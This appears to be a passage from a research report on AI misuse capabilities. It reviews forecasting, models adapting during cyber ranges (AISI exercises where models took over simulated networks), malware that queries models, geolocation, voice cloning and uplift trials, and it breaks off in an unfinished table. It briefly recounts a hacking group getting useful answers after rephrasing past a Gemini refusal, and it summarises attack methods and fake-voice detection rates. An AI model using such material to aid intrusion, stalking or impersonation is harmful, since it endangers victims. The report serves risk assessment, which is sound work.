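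Other evidence is thin and partly second-hand. Alexander, who spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in a test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the staff thought models were still behind the best people on such questions and expected better measurements within months. Conditional prediction therefore has the least evidence of the three predictive skills, although it matters most for planning.

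### Opponents who hide and react

Hardly any of these tests involve someone trying to defeat the forecast. People fighting on the India-Pakistan border do not change course because a ForecastBench entrant has predicted more casualties. The readers in Luxembourg did not know that a model would try to predict their next click. Participants in persuasion experiments can refuse to be persuaded, but no bank calls them to query a payment, and usually no relative is in the room to tell them to hang up.

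The tests provide the kind of information that people guarding against crime conceal. A dataset question in ForecastBench includes the latest value of the relevant statistic, and the Freeciv report lists every civilisation's treasury, cities and military units. An offender would have to find the equivalent facts about a target, which is much of the difficulty of a real plan. Without those facts, a forecast could be far worse than the benchmark suggests, even if the reasoning is good.

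Defenders also respond to attackers, which can make them harder to predict. In Freeciv, the rival civilisations follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Defenders can also limit how predictable they are by making some decisions at random. If a bank decides whether to inspect each new account by the equivalent of a coin toss, each account has a 0.5 probability of inspection. By the formula for the expected Brier score, no forecaster, human or machine, can then expect a score better than 0.25, however capable it is.

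Mai and colleagues' tests of fraud scenarios also don't measure how accurately generative AI predicts events. The researchers reserved the highest grade for answers that anticipate future developments, but the grader judged how useful an answer looked, and there was no real case against which to check the predictions.

Existing results are stronger evidence of risk when the target doesn't resist. Most people who receive a fraudulent appeal don't know that anyone is predicting their response, and the sender can ignore the few who recognise the fraud. Good predictions of average behaviour, together with a demonstrated ability to change what people believe and do, are therefore a more credible warning sign of mass fraud than of an attack on a guarded place. Banks and platforms eventually notice the pattern and change their defences, and the fraudster's success then depends less on the original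 prediction than on how quickly the plan can change.

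## Changing a plan when circumstances change

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel across a city. If roadworks block the usual street, the courier needs another route. If the company moves the courier to a foreign city where buildings have no numbers, the usual way of finding an address stops working. And if a rival keeps turning the road signs to point the wrong way, the courier has to outwit someone who watches and reacts.

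Adaptability includes recovering from a failed step, applying a method in an unfamiliar setting, and responding to an opponent. A model could be good at one of these and poor at another. Public evidence is fairly good on failed steps, recent and limited on unfamiliar settings, and weak on opponents. Nearly all of it comes from tests of computer hacking.

### Adaptability, autonomy and general skill

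Autonomy means acting without a person. A program that sends the same fraudulent email to a million addresses overnight is autonomous but not adaptable. A chatbot that proposes a new approach whenever its user reports a setback is adaptable, but the user still has to carry out the plan. That may be all the help a patient offender needs. But most tests measure autonomy and adaptability together, because evaluators leave a model to work alone and record how far it gets.

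General skill is harder to separate from adaptability, because a model that rarely fails rarely has to recover. Let *p* be the probability that a model completes a step at the first try, and *r* the probability that it notices a failure and finds another way. It then gets past each step with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. If all *n* steps must succeed, independently of each other, it finishes the plan with probability

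[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*]ⁿ

For a plan of 32 steps, this gives:

| Success at first try (*p*) | Recovery after a failure (*r*) | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 3% |
| 90% | 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 90% | 72% |
| 99% | 0% | 72% |

The models in the last two rows finish equally often, although one recovers from most of its failures and the other cannot recover. Completion rates alone therefore don't show whether a model can recover. The two rates would differ greatly in a new setting where first tries fail more often. If *p* fell to 70% for both models, the one that recovers would still finish 38% of its plans, and the other would finish practically none.

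Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, comes closest to measuring adaptability explicitly. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of hacking scenarios that test planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But success rates also rose on separate challenges that use real software and hardware, from 14% to 63% on the easy ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain in the scenarios came from better adaptation. However, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models that do well on single tasks commonly fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or repair errors that they caused themselves.

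Malicious users adapt too, whether or not their tools do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacking group that met a refusal from Google's Gemini model, changed its approach, got useful answers and kept using the new approach afterwards. In this case, only the group adapted. A person who adapts can make up for a model's rigidity, so testing the model alone may understate what the two can do together.

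### The 32-step exercise

The longest public record of such tests comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has built several cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks where people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. In AISI's best-known exercise, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over.

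AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI limited how many tokens (words or parts of words) each model could process. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. A higher limit lets a model try again after a failure, so the gain may partly reflect recovery, but it also gives the model room for careful work that avoids failures.

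The number of steps overstates how far the models got, because the steps differ in length. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise. That is an average of 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the other ten. In later publications AISI estimates 20 hours for the whole exercise, so any conversion of steps into expert time is rough.

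Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which meant taking over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, little more than half the total, even though the model and the network were the same.

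A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, luck could account for much of the difference. Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from better recovery. By the formula above, a model that never recovered could go from finishing 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10 by raising its success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4%.

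AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that its records of progress do not show why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan.

One comparison from the same tests suggests that carrying out a long plan depends partly on abilities other than skill at single tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step exercise, it only matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the seven-month gap as weaker evidence because it has few long exercises and many short tasks.

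By the summer, the 32-step exercise had become too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it.

### A network with no planned way in

The designers of The Last Ones built a sequence of weaknesses into the network, so every model that finished had found a prepared route. For a harder exercise, Zero Energy, AISI built a network with stronger security and deliberately left no route through it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both Astra models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly mastered the earlier exercise, failed every time.

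This is the best public evidence that models can apply their skills in an unfamiliar setting. It also describes how the models worked, which a finishing rate cannot show. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), drawing on the technical report, recounts that AISI gave the models only an objective. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier exercises. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

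The network was only partly unfamiliar, because it was a new arrangement of widely used business software that a model could have learned a great deal about in training. It was also small, with no real users and none of the old equipment found on most companies' networks. AISI had switched off one standard security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. The perfect record is therefore partly due to the network being easier to attack than AISI had planned, although exploiting a mistake is a form of adaptability and real networks contain many mistakes.

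*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes a similarly opportunistic model that came across another model's progress on the same target and built on it, which saved time and money. Some surprising successes need much less ingenuity. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four American companies, including OpenAI and Google, gained access to real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

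### How far open-weight models lag behind

Developers release the best closed models with safeguards and can withdraw them. Neither protection lasts once a developer publishes a model's files, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

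The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company published the model's files. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step exercise on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

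Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon did much better. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new exercises with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), though neither model finished AISI's hardest exercise. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its files in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed about the same while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

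Price also affects how much adaptability an attacker needs. In the July tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. When failure has no consequences, many cheap attempts can partly make up for a model that recovers badly.

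### When someone fights back

The 32-step exercise had nobody defending the network and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed try has a probability *d* of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The chance of getting past the step before that happens is

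*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

If *p* is 20% and *d* is zero because nobody is watching, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone, the chance of getting past the step falls to 71%, and the chance of completing a plan with ten such steps falls from 100% to between 3% and 4%. Persistence therefore helps much less when somebody is watching. A high score on an undefended network may come largely from trial and error that a defender would not allow.

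Tests by human attackers confirm that defenders' behaviour can decide the outcome. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, whose testers got into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated the testers, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

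The Astra models succeeded despite automated protection on the Zero Energy network's machines, but the network had no security staff, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and respond. The result therefore shows that the models can get past fixed defences, but not that they can beat an opponent who changes the defences during the attack.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by running AI attackers and defenders on the same simulated networks at the same time. With no defender, the attacker captured every target in two of the scenarios, which had 6 and 30 machines. Against the most effective arrangement of defenders, it captured none. In a military scenario, it went from taking over 16 machines to none. In a scenario based on a large business, it advanced a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines.

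The scores of zero are weaker evidence about the attacker's adaptability than they seem, because these defenders could repair weaknesses throughout the network, and even an adaptable attacker cannot get through a network with no openings left. The business scenario is more informative because the attacker kept making progress while the defender responded to it.

In that scenario, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines when a smaller model was the defender, as many as with no defender. The smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it did not replace the compromised login details and it locked itself out of the system. Like the government organisation in CISA's test, it had the warning but did not use it well. The researchers include staff of two companies that sell security products, one of which makes the smaller model, so this result goes against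 their commercial interest in showing that AI defence works.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark published in June, reports mixed results for attacking models. Some responded to opposition by altering their software to get past a machine's defences. But they still left warning signs under pressure from defenders, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and got very different results from one run to the next. The study predates the Astra models, whose results on Zero Energy suggest that long sequences are now much less of an obstacle.

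Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders will keep such tests difficult, because better models strengthen both sides. Outside a test, the two sides may not benefit equally. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can let a model experiment on someone else's network, while a company that gives a model control of its own network risks shutting itself down, as the smaller defender did in the business scenario.

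### Malicious software that consults a model

Ordinary malicious software carries its instructions with it. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first cases it had found of malicious software querying a language model while running. A program that can get new instructions this way might be able to adapt to whatever it finds on a victim's computer.

The report lists five families of malicious software that involve AI, four of which consult a model while they run. Google classified two of those four as experimental and two as observed in operations. It also classified the fifth as observed in operations.

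Even the working examples showed little adaptability. A group backed by the Russian government used one against Ukraine, in what Google called its first observation of such software in a live operation. The program prompted an open-weight model to write commands for collecting information, but its prompts were fixed, and it ran the commands without checking them. It had no evident way to detect a failure and try something else.

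One of the experimental programs was meant to have a model rewrite the program's code at intervals so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The developers had left that function switched off, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device. If the function had worked, the code would have changed on a schedule, whether or not anyone had detected the program. Such changes can still help an attacker, because defenders often recognise malicious software by its exact form, but they require much less of a model than working out what a defender has done and planning around it.

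In its full report, Google announces "a new operational phase of AI abuse". In a short summary published the same day, Google (2025) says more cautiously that attackers are "experimenting". On adaptability, the report's details support the cautious wording. But those details are a year old, and the report came out before any model had finished AISI's 32-step exercise.

### Outside computing

Hacking suits a model that learns from its mistakes unusually well, because a computer usually returns a result or an error message within seconds, in text the model can read, and trying again takes little effort. Someone planning a robbery may not find out for days that a step has failed, and the first sign of failure may be their arrest.

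The test closest to the physical world is AISI's seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the study that ended in February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the exercise that involve ordinary office computing, so its failure doesn't show that it is weak with industrial equipment. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The model was still working through a computer network and getting its feedback from software.

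Research on other kinds of crime measures adaptability indirectly, if at all. In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the model had to adjust somewhat to its listener, but the researchers did not separately measure whether it changed its approach when an argument failed. Mai and colleagues scripted their fraud conversations in advance, so the simulated criminal never reported that a step had gone wrong. In the Freeciv studies, models predicted the course of a game without playing it.

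There appears to be no public test of whether a model can help keep a fraud going after a bank changes its checks, revise an attempt to radicalise someone over several weeks, or rework a physical plan when an accomplice drops out. CREST lists "contextual adaptability" as a warning sign specifically for attack planning, where public evidence is weakest.

The results from hacking are some reason to expect progress elsewhere, because noticing errors and thinking of alternatives are useful in any plan. But a model can adjust a plan only if it receives information that something has gone wrong. It can get that information itself on a computer network, but in a street or a warehouse it depends on what someone types or what it can detect in a photograph, a recording or a live video.

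## Working with images, sound and video

A model can use a photograph to detect that a plan has gone wrong, but only if it interprets the photograph correctly. The word "multimodal" covers understanding pictures or sound, producing them, and doing both at once in a live conversation. A system may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a voice-cloning program can imitate someone's speech without being able to answer a question, and a chatbot that describes photographs may be unable to create them.

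These abilities also help with different crimes. A model that understands pictures can help with a physical task, because the user can show it the work instead of describing it. It can also help someone find out where a photograph was taken, and so where a person lives or spends time. Generating voices and faces helps with impersonation and the frauds that depend on it. A model that converses live could help with a physical task by watching through a camera, or with impersonation by imitating someone's voice on a phone call.

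### Pictures from the laboratory

The most detailed public evidence on how well models understand images comes from biology, where evaluators worry that a model could guide an untrained person through work that normally takes years of practice. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, and researchers at the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this kind of practical help, according to the centre's newsletter *AISN 52*. SecureBio says the test has 322 questions, mostly about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. They cover fundamental knowledge, visual knowledge and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and seldom write down.

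In April 2025, the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* recorded that models including OpenAI's o3 had outperformed virologists with doctorates. Scores have kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, so the scores reflect a model's knowledge rather than what it would tell an ordinary user.

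A model may score well on a test with pictures without being good at reading them. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) used only the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and o3 still did twice as well as expert virologists. Much of the models' lead over experts therefore comes from knowledge and reasoning.

Models must have used images to reach some of the newest scores, though. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, leaves out 172 VCT questions because they need images. A model that got all of those wrong could score at most 47% on the full set of 322. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%, so it must have got at least about a quarter of the image questions right, even if it made no mistakes on the text questions. Some of those correct answers could have come from lucky guesses or clues in the wording,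 but the model scored about the same on a newer version that SecureBio designed to resist such shortcuts.

The AI Security Institute has tested how well models troubleshoot failed experiments, with and without images. On text-only questions, a model first outperformed experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. The institute also asked questions that combined text with images, such as pictures of bacterial colonies in a dish, as a beginner asking for help might do. On these, models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when one model outscored the experts on two of three tasks.

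Models took about a year longer to reach expert level when the questions included pictures, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Three tasks are too few to show how widely this result holds. The ability to interpret images matters particularly for beginners, who may not know which details of a problem are important and can send a photograph instead of describing it in words as an expert could.

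Advice that scores well may still not enable someone to complete the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial with 153 beginners in which AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the full set of core laboratory tasks.

### Simple pictures that models misread

Models that outperform virologists can still fail at things a child can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is shown several coffee mugs and has to say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

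The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, they averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

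The 73% figure is a share of the mistakes, so it depends partly on how many picture questions the exam contains. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so it is good at finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 picture questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

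Even rare mistakes add up over several pictures, as they do over the steps of a plan. A model that reads 97% of pictures correctly will get through ten without an error only about 74% of the time. An expert would often notice a misreading. Beginners who depend on the model stand to gain most from its help, but they are less likely to notice its mistakes.

Models are similarly unreliable with scientific images, which are harder to read. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results from 161 tasks that require reading scientific images, such as those of gels, which laboratories use to separate proteins by size. Each model tried every task three times and could use software to enlarge or measure the image. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 64% of the tasks.

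GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three tries, but GPT-6 Astra was right all three times on 63% of the tasks and Kimi on 45%. A comparison based on the best of several tries would not have shown this difference. The difference matters less to someone who can check each answer and try again than to someone who has to act on the first one.

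Viewing an image more times did not always help. One task was to find a faint protein spot and estimate the protein's size from the spot's position. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and got it right. Grok 4.7 viewed versions of the image 20 times and got it wrong, apparently because it measured the printed label's position instead of the spot's.

OpenAI's own life sciences benchmark shows a similar pattern. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those that involved figures, large sequence files or web links. For GPT-5.5, the pass rates were 29.9% and 21.9%. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the marks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*. The drop cannot be attributed to vision alone, because the harder group includes long files and links as well as pictures.

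These tests may also be easier than real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) warns that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Researchers tend to publish their clearest pictures, while a beginner's picture of a failed experiment will probably be unclear.

### Finding where a photograph comes from

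Geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows. It helps rescuers after a disaster and journalists checking a video. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for geolocation, lists stalking, targeted harassment and illicit tracking among the possible misuses.

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, compared 25 models on four collections of photographs, after removing any location data stored in the files. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the most accurate on all four:

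| Photographs | GPT-4.1's guesses close to the true location |
|---|---|
| 1,000 resembling posts on social media | 61% within 1 km |
| 237 from the photo-sharing site Flickr | 23% within 1 km |
| 3,000 from Flickr | 19% within 1 km |
| 500 street views from around the world | 12% within 100 km |

Scores varied greatly with the type of photograph. About 85% of the images in the social-media collection contained some written text, and many had other distinctive features, while a street view may show only a road and some trees. The first row, which has the highest score, matters most for privacy because its images are closest to what people post about themselves.

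A location guess accurate to within 1 km leaves an area of about 3.1 square kilometres, which contains roughly 16,000 people in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. Such a guess would seldom lead a stranger to someone's door, but it could be enough for an abusive former partner who already knows the person's habits, workplace or friends and lacks only the neighbourhood.

Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested how accurately models could locate Korean street views with and without captions. Captions that gave clues to the location substantially improved accuracy, and the kind of input affected accuracy more than the model's size or design did. Accuracy scores from photographs alone may therefore understate the danger to someone whose posts also describe where they have been.

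Skilled hobbyists can work out where a photograph was taken without a model, but an offender may have neither the skill nor anyone to ask. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which o3 was far more accurate than non-experts on photographs that could compromise someone's privacy. This suggests that models mainly give ordinary people an ability that used to take practice.

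All these results are from 2025, and newer models may be considerably better. Rankings of models also need caution, because *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that they can be reversed by "photographer leakage", in which a photograph reveals who took it. A model may do well by recognising a photographer whose other pictures were in its training data, which would be little use on pictures by people who weren't in that data.

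### Synthetic voices and faces

Impersonation depends on whether people believe the result. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study in which participants thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice came from AI, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing if half the voices were real.

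*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether audio clips were real or fake. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in a similar study in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%.

Players in the later study mistook real speech for fake more often but caught no more fakes, which suggests that people had become worse at telling the two apart. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people are no worse at noticing fakes and have only become more suspicious of real speech, but greater suspicion alone would also have led them to catch more fakes. Some of the change may come from the clips, because the later study used different real recordings and 138 voice systems instead of 13.

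The detection rate for fakes also varied by system. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services and about 75% of those from some older designs. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, so the finding that commercial voices are the most convincing suits the company. However, he and Choong have published the individual judgements for others to check.

Such accuracy would be of little use on the telephone, where most calls are genuine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls use a fake voice, and that people judge calls as well as the players judged clips. They would suspect 71 of the fake calls, but also about 3,550 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2% of their suspicions would be right. People would soon learn to ignore them, and fraudsters would benefit.

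Detection rates were even lower in other experiments. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. When the whole recording was synthetic, they did worse than chance. Yet they rated the sound quality of synthetic and real speech differently, which suggests that they heard a difference but didn't recognise it as a sign of synthetic speech. The sample was small, and marking passages is harder than judging a whole clip.

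Software is better than people at detecting fake voices. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time. But they warn that such detectors often fail on voice systems they were not trained on, and criminals can use a new system.

Müller and Choong review somewhat older evidence on faces and video. A 2024 analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants found that, across all types of material, people correctly judged what was real or fake 55.5% of the time. They did best on sound, at 62%, and worse on pictures and video. Many of those studies must have used cruder fakes than current systems produce.

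Fraudsters have already used imperfect fakes. One case Müller and Choong cite is that of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, which CNN reported in February 2024. The same year, the United States' Federal Communications Commission proposed a $6 million fine against a political consultant over automated calls with an AI-generated voice. A fake only has to convince one person who has no reason to doubt it, whereas participants in an experiment know that some of what they hear is fake.

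### Live conversation

Players in the listening game could replay a clip as often as they liked, but someone on the phone usually hears each sentence once, perhaps while the caller insists that a payment is urgent. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies used short clips without context, often of neutral sentences. It uses synthetic and human voices in telephone scam scripts instead, which is closer to a real fraud, although a script does not respond to what the listener says.

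On a live call, the listener can also test the caller by asking something only the real person would know. A recording cannot answer, but a system that understands speech and replies in a cloned voice could try, although it would have to reply without a suspicious pause. Google DeepMind's experiments showed that a model can change people's minds in conversation, and the listening studies show that cloned voices can pass for real ones. Neither result shows how well one system can do both at once.

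Someone who sends photographs during a physical task has to suspect a problem before asking about it. A model with a live camera feed might detect a mistake as the user makes it, if it interprets the video correctly. The weaknesses that Kelly and colleagues found with single pictures are a reason to doubt that it would, since a long video gives a model many more chances to be wrong.

### Is multimodal skill a warning in itself?

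In the laboratory, multimodal skill mostly makes a model's other skills easier to use. A model that knows biology can already advise anyone able to describe a failed experiment, and reading photographs extends that help to people who cannot describe it. Without knowledge of biology, the ability to read the photograph is no help. Progress in reading images is therefore a warning sign only when the model also has dangerous knowledge that users could not otherwise apply because they cannot describe their problem.

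Geolocation is a more direct threat, because a person's location may be the only information a stalker still needs. But it too depends on general knowledge, such as knowledge of languages, plants and road signs, so a model may get better at it without any improvement in vision.

Voice cloning comes closest to being a warning sign by itself. Families and companies have long treated a familiar voice as proof of identity, and a good clone defeats that check even if the words are ordinary and a human wrote them. However, improvements in cloning may soon stop being a useful indicator. Players in the listening game judged 61.3% of commercial fakes and 35.9% of real recordings to be fake. Once those two rates are equal, people cannot tell cloned voices from real ones, and better clones will not fool them more often. Any later rise in fraud would have to come from something else, such as lower prices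 or systems that can hold a conversation.

Researchers have rarely tested these abilities for misuse. Rauh and colleagues found hardly any tests of audio or video output, and the AI Security Institute's fraud study used only text. In 2025, Grainge and colleagues found little systematic research on geolocation by general-purpose models.

Developers do not always run all of a multimodal test. Reflection AI left out the VCT's 172 image questions, which are more than half of the test by either SecureBio's count (322 questions) or Reflection's own (279). This is reasonable for a model that handles only text, but the score is not comparable with scores on the full test. Two models could get the same published score even if only one can look at a beginner's photograph and explain what went wrong.

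## What a person gains by working with a model

A model's explanation of why an experiment failed matters for misuse only if it gets a beginner further than a web search would have. This extra progress is called uplift. Most of the tests described so far score a model working alone, but in many feared misuses a person decides what to ask, judges the answer and does the work. Uplift trials come closest to these cases because they test the person and the model together.

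Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has applied it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the term, but has applied it to the improvement from one model version to the next, with no person involved. Two claims of "no uplift" may therefore mean different things.

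### Three conditions and two ratios

A comparison of people who have a model with people who don't can show that the model helps, but it can't show whether the people contribute anything. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend at least three conditions: a person alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and the two together. They then calculate two ratios. The uplift ratio is

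U = (person with model) / (person alone)

and the synergy ratio is

S = (person with model) / (the better of the two alone)

Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of tasks with a web search, the model completes 40% by itself, and novices with the model complete 30%. Then U = 30/10 = 3 and S = 30/40 = 0.75. The novices do three times as well with the model as with a web search, but they would have done better by handing in the model's work unchanged. Perhaps they asked muddled questions or rejected correct answers.

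A trial without the model-alone condition would have shown the threefold gain but not the 40%. When S is below 1, U may understate what more practised users will achieve with the same model. When S is above 1, the person adds something, and a benchmark of the model alone will understate what the pair can do. If a model cannot do any of the work alone, such as handling laboratory equipment, its score is zero and the two ratios are equal.

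### When the uplift ratio misleads

U is easy to understand, but it can give a false impression when people rarely succeed without the model. Here are three invented cases:

| Person alone | Person with model | U | Gain in percentage points | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 20 | 200 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 | 400 |

The ratio is highest where the model produces the fewest extra successes. It is also limited, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a U of 5 as an example threshold for concern, but no model could reach that on a task where people already succeed more than 20% of the time, however dangerous the task.

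Chance also has a large effect when successes are rare. If one person in 100 succeeds without the model and three in 100 succeed with it, U is 3 because of two extra successes. If nobody succeeds without it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made something impossible possible. That makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a small trial cannot establish this. If the true rate is 5%, a group of 20 still has a 36% chance of producing no successes.

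Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that a ratio makes results comparable across different measures, including experts' ratings. This is true only if zero on the scale means "nothing achieved". If experts give two plans 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio U is 2. On a scale from 1 to 11, the same judgements become 3 and 5, and U falls to about 1.7.

The review lists nine earlier public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, most of which concerned biological or chemical weapons. Five yielded values of U, between 0.94 and 2.5. The other four published no figure, and only one of the nine released its data.

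### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial tested whether models help beginners with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The scientists who judged their work did not know who had used a model.

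The main measure was success at all three "core" tasks, which resemble stages in making a virus, though the trial used a harmless one. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) succeeded, so U was 0.79. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

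| Task | With models | Internet only | U |
|---|---|---|---|
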